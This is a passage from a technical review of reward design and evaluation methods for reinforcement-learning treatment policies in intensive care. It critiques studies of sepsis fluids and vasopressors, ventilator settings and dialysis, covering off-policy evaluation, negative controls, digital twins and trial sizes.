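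Q-values and recorded outcomes also differ in what they measure for the treatments that clinicians did give. A Q-value learned by Q-learning predicts what would happen if the program took over in the next hour, but the recorded outcome depends on the clinicians' later decisions. Suppose one patient had poor settings and 50 percent of readings in range, but would have had 90 percent under the program. Another patient had 80 percent in range and would have had 82 percent. A program that predicted this correctly would assign the first patient a higher Q-value than the second, which would lower the correlation between its Q-values and the recorded readings.

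To avoid this, researchers can learn the values of the clinicians' policy under each reward and compare those values with the records. They then have to evaluate the learned policy separately.

Some sepsis studies have tried to test a learned policy by plotting mortality against the difference between the recommended and the actual dose. Gottesman and colleagues found that mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, but they found the same U-shaped curve for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three curves apart.

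This happens partly because doses rise with severity. The lowest three of the four dose ranges also contain small amounts, so most recommendations are close to zero on the plot's scale. The two bad policies served as *negative controls*, cases in which a sound test should find nothing.

Correlations with learned values need similar controls, such as a model that predicts outcomes from the patient's state and ignores the treatment. If this model's correlation is as high as the program's, the result is not evidence that the program can distinguish good settings from bad ones.

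### What studies should report

Most of these remedies have precedents, but no study discussed so far has combined them. The table separates what researchers have already done from what is only a proposal here:

| What to report | What researchers have done | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values for survival, safe readings and time on the ventilator, with the same γ | Cheng and colleagues learned separate values for four goals of blood testing | Using separate values to compare ventilation rewards |
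| Safety measures outside the reward | Xu and colleagues kept mortality out of the reward, but not out of its selection | Keeping measures such as airway pressure out of the whole design |
| Results that account for death | Trials use VFD, or compare survivors separately | Splitting learned values by outcome and length of stay |
| Correlations within levels of severity | Tu and colleagues provide a method and software | Applying the method to learned values |
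| Negative controls | Gottesman and colleagues tested random treatment and no treatment | Adding a model that ignores treatment |
| Margins of error based on patients | Xu and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for policy scores | Giving intervals for correlations and for the differences between them |
| Several training runs | *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports five per program | Doing the same for every reward in a comparison |

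Separate values would make it clear which part of a reward is responsible for a correlation. For a fixed policy and a single discount factor, the values simply add up. The IntelliLung reward, for example, would give

Q = Q(range) + Q(time) + w × Q(VFD)

Researchers could then change w and recalculate every correlation without retraining. This works for the values of the clinicians' policy but not for values from Q-learning, because each new w can change the best policy.

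The blood-testing study shows why the list should include negative controls. Cheng and colleagues compared their policy with three that ordered tests at random. According to Riachi and colleagues, the evaluation often rated the random policies above the clinicians. It estimated that ordering tests 1 percent of the time would yield more information than the clinicians' more frequent testing. Riachi and colleagues suspect that a poor model of the clinicians' decisions caused this implausible result.

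Margins of error should be calculated with the patient as the unit, not the hour. In the IntelliLung test set, counting each of the roughly 250,000 hours as independent would make the margins about ten times too narrow.

The margins should also include variation between training runs. If runs vary as much as those of Eghbali and colleagues (standard deviation 0.035) and the sampling error is 0.02, the 95 percent margin is about 0.08 for a single run and about 0.05 for the average of five.

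The extra work is modest. Three goals with five runs each require 15 sets of values for the clinicians' policy, and the same 15 work for every weighting of those goals. The bootstrap intervals and the splits by outcome, length and severity need only those stored values and the patients' records.

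## Scoring policies from different rewards on common ground

Learned values are predictions about patients, but a hospital would use the policy. To find out which reward leads to better treatment, researchers can train a policy on each reward and score all the policies with the same measure. That measure usually favors one of them, because counting safe oxygen readings helps a policy trained to keep those readings in range, and counting deaths helps a policy trained on survival. A win is therefore more informative when it comes on the measure that the rival policy was trained for.

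### Two ventilation policies scored on survival

Kondrup and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. They trained DeepVent once on 90-day survival alone and once with changes in the APACHE II severity score added. Both versions used conservative Q-learning. The team then scored both policies by FQE with the survival reward only, so the APACHE II points didn't count. They also scored the physicians and an imitation program that had learned to predict the physicians' choices. The last column of the table converts each value into a survival rate, as if there were no discounting:

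| Policy | Average value (± standard error) | Implied survival |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.502 ± 0.007 | 75.1% |
| Imitation of physicians | 0.572 ± 0.002 | 78.6% |
| DeepVent, survival only | 0.729 ± 0.002 | 86.5% |
| DeepVent, survival and APACHE II | 0.743 ± 0.005 | 87.2% |

The policy that had also learned from APACHE II scored higher on survival than the policy that had learned from survival alone. This can happen when data are limited, if the severity score helps the program find good treatments sooner. With unlimited data, the policy that learned from survival alone would score at least as high, because it would be the best possible policy for survival.

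The lead is small, though, at 0.014, or 0.7 percentage points of survival. This is about 2.6 times its standard error. If the standard errors measure only variation across the five training runs, they omit the uncertainty from which patients happened to be sampled.

The imitation program gives an idea of how far to trust such a difference. It should be worth about as much as the physicians it copies, but its estimated value is 0.07 higher, five times the gap between the two DeepVent policies. Some of this may be real, since a program that copies the most common choice leaves out the physicians' unusual ones. But the physicians' value comes directly from recorded outcomes, while the other three come from FQE, so FQE may also be too optimistic. Its error would cancel out of the comparison between the two DeepVent policies if it were the same for both, but not if it grew as a policy departed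 from the records.

Discounting may also have put the survival-only version at a disadvantage. If Kondrup and colleagues used their discount factor of 0.75 for both versions, a survival reward three days away was discounted to almost nothing, while the APACHE II reward still arrived every four hours. A survival-only policy trained with a factor of 0.99 might have performed as well as the APACHE II version.

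### Sepsis policies without a neutral score

Drudi and colleagues compared a sepsis policy trained on 90-day survival with one whose reward also subtracted points whenever mean blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. They report 95 percent lower bounds on the policies' values of 86.01 for survival alone and 88.64 with the blood pressure penalty. They apparently scored each policy under its own reward, which would normally rule out comparing the two values.

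The second reward is the first minus some penalties, so no policy can score higher under the second than under the first. If the bound of 88.64 is correct, the blood pressure policy would be worth at least 88.64 on survival alone.

The policy trained with the penalty has the higher lower bound, 88.64 versus 86.01, but it isn't necessarily better, because the survival-only policy's true value could be well above 88.64. A lower bound depends on how precise the estimate is as well as on how good the policy is, and estimates are more precise for policies that stay close to what clinicians did. For patients with low blood pressure, the policy with the penalty gave less fluid and chose aggressive vasopressor doses more often than the survival-only policy, as one would expect from a reward that credits the drug's direct effect.

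Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, compared seven intermediate rewards on 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III. They built the rewards from three pairs of measurements. The first pair is SOFA and quick SOFA, a shorter bedside score. The second is blood pressure and lactate, which doctors use to diagnose septic shock. The third is blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a measure of how slowly blood clots. A separate model had picked out these two as the most important indicators of mortality in the data. Each reward adds up the changes in its measurements, passed through tanh, with weights inferred from the clinicians' behaviour.

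To express the results as mortality, the researchers plotted mortality against the Q-values of the recorded treatment. They then estimated each policy's return with a doubly robust method and read the matching mortality from this curve:

| Measurements in the reward | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA pair | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Shock pair | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting pair | −0.025 | 14.7% |
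| SOFA and shock pairs | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA pair, oxygen and clotting pair | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Shock pair, oxygen and clotting pair | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All three pairs | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The choice of reward changes estimated mortality by almost six percentage points, twice the best policy's improvement over the clinicians. The reward terms also interact. The shock pair alone gives the worst policy, but adding oxygen and clotting gives the best, and then adding SOFA makes the result worse again.

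These differences may come partly from the scoring. Yu and Huang don't say whether they calculated all the returns under one reward. If each policy's return is in the units of its own reward, a single curve cannot convert all of them into mortality. In the table, the oxygen and clotting policy has a slightly higher return than the SOFA policy but also a higher mortality, which is impossible on a curve where mortality always falls as return rises. All seven policies favored medium doses of both treatments, while clinicians most often gave high doses.

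The comparison included no survival-only policy, so it can't show whether intermediate rewards are better than a mortality reward. It also favored the oxygen and clotting pair, because the researchers chose these measurements for their link with mortality in the same database they used to estimate mortality.

### When a language model writes the reward

The broadest comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who developed medR. In this method, a language model writes the reward as computer code. It produces 20 versions, and the researchers select one by how well it follows patients' outcomes, relies on recent measurements and favors efficient treatment. All versions share the same structure:

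r = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ wᵢ × Sᵢ × Uᵢ

For each measurement i, Sᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 for how healthy the value is, and Uᵢ is a weight that shrinks as the measurement gets older. The factor δ(t) shrinks the whole potential over time, so early recovery is rewarded more than late recovery. C(a) is a penalty for treatment that rises with the dose, and λ sets its weight.

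In the published example for sepsis, the best mean blood pressure is 75 mmHg, a six-hour-old reading counts 37 percent as much as a fresh one, and δ halves every 48 hours. Each treatment has five dose levels, from 0 to 4, and each step up subtracts another 0.0625 points per hour. The highest doses of fluid and vasopressor together therefore subtract 0.5 points per hour.

Most of this reward is potential-based shaping, which normally leaves the best policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues want the reward to change it, so they don't add the shaping to a reward for survival, and they keep the potential at the last step instead of setting it to zero. The total over an episode of T steps is then

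γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) − discounted treatment costs

The program can influence only the last state and the costs. If the last potential were zero, only the costs would remain, and the best policy would be to never treat anyone.

The treatment penalties in the sepsis example are very high, even with the last potential included. After 72 hours, discounting and the decay of δ together leave 17 percent of the potential, so a patient in perfect condition adds at most 0.17 points. Three hours of the lowest vasopressor dose subtract about 0.19. If every episode lasted 72 hours, a program that calculated all values exactly would give almost no treatment.

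Early deaths cause another problem. If a patient dies after 12 hours and the last recorded state has a health score of 0.3 out of 1 before the decay over time, that state adds about 0.22 points, more than a perfect state adds after 72 hours. Setting the potential to zero at death would fix this, but the published example doesn't do so.

The treatment penalties could also explain part of the reward's correlation with patient outcomes. Giving both treatments at the highest dose for 72 hours subtracts about 26 points, while the potential can change the total by little more than 1. The total for a recorded stay therefore depends mostly on the doses. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the reward would correlate with mortality even if its health scores were useless. The code used in training may have different penalties, since the published example leaves one variable undefined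 and could not run as printed.

### Seven ways to train a policy

Xu and colleagues tested medR on three tasks with one-hour steps: fluid and vasopressor doses for 7,501 sepsis patients, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and the intensity of continuous dialysis for 857. They compared it with several alternatives:

- A survival-only reward gives 100 points for survival and −100 for death.
- An intermediate reward uses SOFA for sepsis, a published ventilation reward, or an estimate of kidney function for dialysis.
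- A combined reward adds survival to intermediate points.
- A language model reads each patient's whole record and spreads 15 points for survival, or −15 for death, over the steps it considers decisive.
- A language model writes a reward in a single attempt, without medR's structure or selection.

For each task, the learning algorithm was the same for all rewards. The researchers scored every policy by weighted importance sampling, using another reward that the language model DeepSeek-R1 had written and that played no part in training:

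| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Combined | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Credit assigned by a language model | −17.9 | −20.7 | −39.0 |
| Single attempt, GPT-5 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Single attempt, Qwen3-Max | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR, GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

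In sepsis and ventilation, the survival-only policy scored lowest of the trained policies. In dialysis it scored about as well as the best, but the 95 percent intervals (−51 to −17 for survival only, −53 to −17 for medR) are too wide to distinguish any of the trained policies from one another.

The sepsis column also shows that little of the improvement needed a language model. A reward based on SOFA alone reached −13.1, and its interval overlaps with medR's. The combined reward gave a worse policy than the intermediate reward in sepsis and made almost no difference in ventilation. In sepsis, the final reward may have outweighed the intermediate points, but the combined reward came from a different study than the SOFA reward, so the two may differ in other ways.

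Xu and colleagues conclude that mortality should be used to judge a reward, not as the reward itself. But they didn't score the policies on mortality, so a policy trained only on survival could save more lives and still rank last in their table because it led to worse readings or used higher doses.

They also give no formula for the scoring reward, so readers can't check what it favors. If it resembles medR, most of the score could come from dose penalties. Changes in a potential between 0 and 1 can't add up to −54, but dose penalties over dozens of hours could. A low-dose policy would then score well whether or not its patients recovered. This would also explain the good result for SOFA, since the original SOFA score rises when a patient receives norepinephrine. Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on the conventional rewards tended to give higher doses than the medR policy.

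The reported improvements over clinicians of 77, 67 and 60 percent mean little because the scale has no natural zero. If the scoring reward gave every sepsis patient 60 extra points, clinicians would score 5.5 and medR 47.6, and the same gap between them would be a 766 percent improvement instead of 77 percent.

Weighted importance sampling adds its own uncertainty. Among sepsis survivors, the policies matched the clinicians' exact combination of doses in only 25 to 28 percent of the steps, so a few patients may receive most of the weight. The narrow bootstrap intervals for sepsis, about one point either way, don't rule this out, because resampling the test set cannot show what would have happened to other patients.

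Xu and colleagues also count agreement with clinicians in a policy's favor. In sepsis, the survival-only policy agreed with clinicians in 25.4 percent of steps, compared with 27.7 percent for medR, which they take as a sign that the survival-only policy couldn't distinguish good treatment from luck. But on Xu and colleagues' own score, the clinicians' treatment was worse than every learned policy in all three tasks. One can reconcile these positions by arguing that survivors received better treatment than other patients, but survivors were also less ill to begin with.

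### Changing the weights of the score

Roggeveen and colleagues score policies under several rewards instead of choosing one. Their program for COVID-19 patients combines a final reward for the patient's outcome with intermediate rewards for gas exchange. The intermediate rewards depend on oxygen pressure relative to the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and on *dead space*, the part of each breath that doesn't contribute to gas exchange. Nobody knows the right balance between the final and intermediate rewards, so the team trained policies with six weights, from 0.25 to 8, and then scored each promising policy under the other five weights as well as its own. They call this *cross off-policy evaluation*.

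Roggeveen and colleagues were responding to earlier evidence that small changes in the reward can profoundly change the policy. They cite *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, a 2020 sensitivity analysis in which Lu, Shahn and colleagues studied one deep Q-learning method for sepsis.

The experiment was very large for the number of patients. From 1,118 admissions, Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models with different settings and took two policies from each:

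- The *greedy* policy always chooses the treatment with the highest Q-value.
- The *king-knight* policy, named after chess pieces, may move each of the two ventilator settings by at most one step at a time while the patient is on the ventilator, and limits when it may recommend taking the patient off.

Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under the reward they had learned from, but only 9,635 of those also did well under the other weights. The remaining 44 percent of the 17,182 had looked good only because of the weight used to score them.

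A short calculation shows what the test demands. Suppose the weight w multiplies the intermediate part. For a fixed policy, its estimated lead over the clinicians is then

lead = lead on final outcomes + w × lead on gas exchange

For example, a policy might gain 10 points on final outcomes and lose 2 on gas exchange. It leads by 8 points at w = 1 and by 2 at w = 4, but trails by 6 at w = 8. The lead is linear in w, so a policy that is ahead at both 0.25 and 8 is ahead at every weight in between. Those two weights alone decide which policies pass, apart from any irregularities in the estimator.

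So almost every policy that passes must do about as well as the clinicians or better on both parts. This protects against policies that sacrifice one for the other, but, as Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that both are good in themselves. In the ARDS Network trial, smaller breaths worsened early oxygen readings but improved survival. A policy that made the same trade-off could fail at a weight of 8.

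Many errors also remain when the weights change, because all six scores use the same patients, the same model of the physicians' behaviour and the same estimator. Only about 335 admissions were available for testing, averaging some 300 hourly steps each, so some of the 138,240 candidates will pass by luck. Roggeveen and colleagues show a model that did well under all the weights but consistently gave low values to one combination of high pressure and high oxygen. They consider this bias a possible reason to reject the model, and conclude that clinicians also need to inspect the policies that pass.

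For that inspection, they use delta-Q:

delta-Q = Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, physician's action)

If the program's choice of 60 percent oxygen has a value of 48 and the physician's choice of 50 percent has a value of 45, delta-Q is 3. A delta-Q of zero means the program assigns both choices the same value. Delta-Q is never negative for a greedy policy, because it always takes the highest-valued action. It can be negative for the king-knight policy, which may have to pass over the highest-valued action if that action is more than one step away.

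Delta-Q was largest where doctors had used low pressure and low oxygen, and smallest at the highest settings. Roggeveen and colleagues take this to mean that the lower settings have the most room for improvement. They also suggest that a sudden change in delta-Q could prompt doctors to reassess a patient.

A large delta-Q can also come from overestimating an action's value. If the true value of 60 percent oxygen in the example were 44, the physician's choice would be better by one point, but delta-Q would still be 3. The program had no conservative penalty to limit such errors. Delta-Q is also measured in the units of its reward, so it can't show which of two rewards leads to more improvement.

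### Testing ventilation policies on digital twins

Researchers can run a policy on a simulated patient and watch the result. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with 98 *digital twins*, computer models of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each twin has its own lung stiffness, airway resistance and starting blood gases, within a range calibrated on patient data from Aachen University Hospital. Equations for the movement of air and blood are used to predict how each twin responds to new ventilator settings.

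The study introduces T-CQL, a version of conservative Q-learning that uses the patient's recent history and is more cautious in unfamiliar states. Its reward is 1 for 90-day survival and −1 for death. At the other steps, the reward gives equal weight to improvement in APACHE II and a fall in *driving pressure*, the difference between the highest and lowest airway pressure in each breath. High driving pressure is a warning sign for lung injury, which most earlier rewards didn't measure. T-CQL was trained on data from 11,585 patients and chose among 13,440 combinations of five settings.

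The researchers compared it with three other methods: DeepVent's, a double Q-network without safeguards, and batch-constrained Q-learning, which avoids actions that rarely occur in the records. In the twins, they checked whether a policy kept blood oxygen pressure at 60 mmHg or more, carbon dioxide pressure at 60 mmHg or less and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH₂O or less. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of twins:

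| Policy | FQE value | Correlation with estimated mortality | Twins within all limits | Twins with lower driving pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-CQL | 0.87 ± 0.05 | −0.49 | 47 (48.0%) | 44 (44.9%) |
| Clinicians | 0.46 ± 0.01 | not reported | 43 (43.9%) | 37 (37.8%) |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 ± 0.09 | −0.30 | 41 (41.8%) | 40 (40.8%) |
| DeepVent's method | 0.79 ± 0.13 | −0.38 | 34 (34.7%) | 33 (33.7%) |
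| Double Q-network | excluded | excluded | 22 (22.4%) | 20 (20.4%) |

DeepVent's method scored far higher than the clinicians on FQE, but in the twins it stayed within the limits less often than they did. The Spearman correlation between the FQE and safety rankings is only 0.2 for the four policies with an FQE value. The correlations with mortality were no better a guide.

The researchers see this as a weakness of evaluation from stored records, but it could also arise because the two scores measure different things. FQE estimates a return that depends heavily on 90-day survival, while the twin scores measure blood gases and airway pressure, so a policy could in principle improve one and not the other. The twins can't be used to tell which explanation is right because they don't simulate whether a patient is alive after 90 days.

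The double Q-network failed both kinds of test. Without intermediate rewards, no policy can be worth more than 1, but FQE estimated the double Q-network's value at above 1 for unusual patients. It also met the safety limits in the fewest twins. Checking for impossible values can therefore catch a badly overestimated policy, but it did not flag DeepVent's method, whose value stayed below 1.

With 98 twins, the smaller differences are uncertain. T-CQL leads the clinicians by four twins, and DeepVent trails them by nine. Whether chance could explain DeepVent's deficit depends on how many twins had different outcomes under DeepVent and the clinicians. If DeepVent failed in nine twins where the clinicians succeeded and matched them in the rest, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it failed in 24 where they succeeded and succeeded in 15 where they failed, the difference could easily be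 luck. The published totals are consistent with both cases. The reported standard deviations, between 0.15 and 2.6 percentage points for the safety limits, measure variation between repeated runs, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, either. T-CQL uses a different algorithm from DeepVent's method, and it isn't clear whether the researchers retrained DeepVent's method with the new reward. If they didn't, T-CQL had an advantage because it had learned from driving pressure, which the test measured. A clean experiment would train T-CQL once on survival alone and once with each intermediate reward, then test all the resulting policies on the same twins.

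### Keeping the safety score out of the reward

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a sepsis simulator that could be used for experiments of this kind. They used the records of individual MIMIC-III patients to model how six measurements change over time and respond to treatment. Each model combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them. Policies can interact with these simulated patients or learn offline from records the simulator produces.

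The reward in the sepsis version follows SOFA and penalizes vasopressor use. A separate safety score measures the share of time lactate stays below 4 mmol/L. Comparing the two can show when a policy improves its reward at the expense of lactate control.

The researchers compared policies trained on all patients, on groups of similar patients and on single patients, with treatment changes at fixed or flexible times, but they didn't compare rewards. In 70 simulated test patients, flexible timing lowered the average SOFA score of the group-level policies from 7.23 to 7.16, but time in the safe lactate range also fell, from 91.5 to 88.4 percent. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and each policy was trained only once.

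The contrast is larger in a version for patients with low blood pressure. Under the group-level policies with fixed timing, mean blood pressure averaged 81 mmHg, just above the target range of 65 to 80, and was at least 65 for 77 percent of the time. With flexible timing, it averaged 73, near the middle of the range, but was at least 65 for only 62 percent of the time. Flexible timing looks better on the averages for the ten test patients, but it left patients with dangerously low pressure for longer.

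A simulator learned from hospital records can also inherit their confounding. If patients received the most vasopressor when they were sickest, the model may treat the drug as a cause of their decline. The built-in physiology limits this error but may not remove it, and every policy would be tested against the same mistaken response. The digital twins depend less on treatment records because their equations describe the mechanics of breathing, but they are limited to the processes in those equations.

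In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning for clinical decisions over time. Basu and Precup also worked on DeepVent. The three want researchers to benchmark reward designs and publish them as contributions in their own right. Simulators make such benchmarks practical because researchers can test policies trained on different rewards on the same simulated patients and score them with the same measures, independent of those rewards.

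### From simulation to patients

Patients' outcomes under a policy are its strongest test, but studies have rarely measured them. A 2024 systematic review by Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, which the T-CQL study cites, found that reinforcement learning systems for critically ill patients relied on retrospective evaluation. Kondrup and colleagues suggest first using DeepVent to make recommendations that physicians can accept or reject, and moving to full automation later. They expect the first stage to carry "practically no risks for patients". That would require physicians to recognize bad recommendations, which is hardest when the recommendations are plausible.

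The DeepVent estimates give an idea of how large a trial would have to be. For a difference d between two survival rates, a common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each group at

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average survival rate. This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If DeepVent really raised survival from 75.1 to 87.2 percent, fewer than 200 patients per group would be enough to show it. If the choice between its two rewards changes survival by only 0.7 percentage points, a trial would need about 37,000 patients per group to find out which reward is better.
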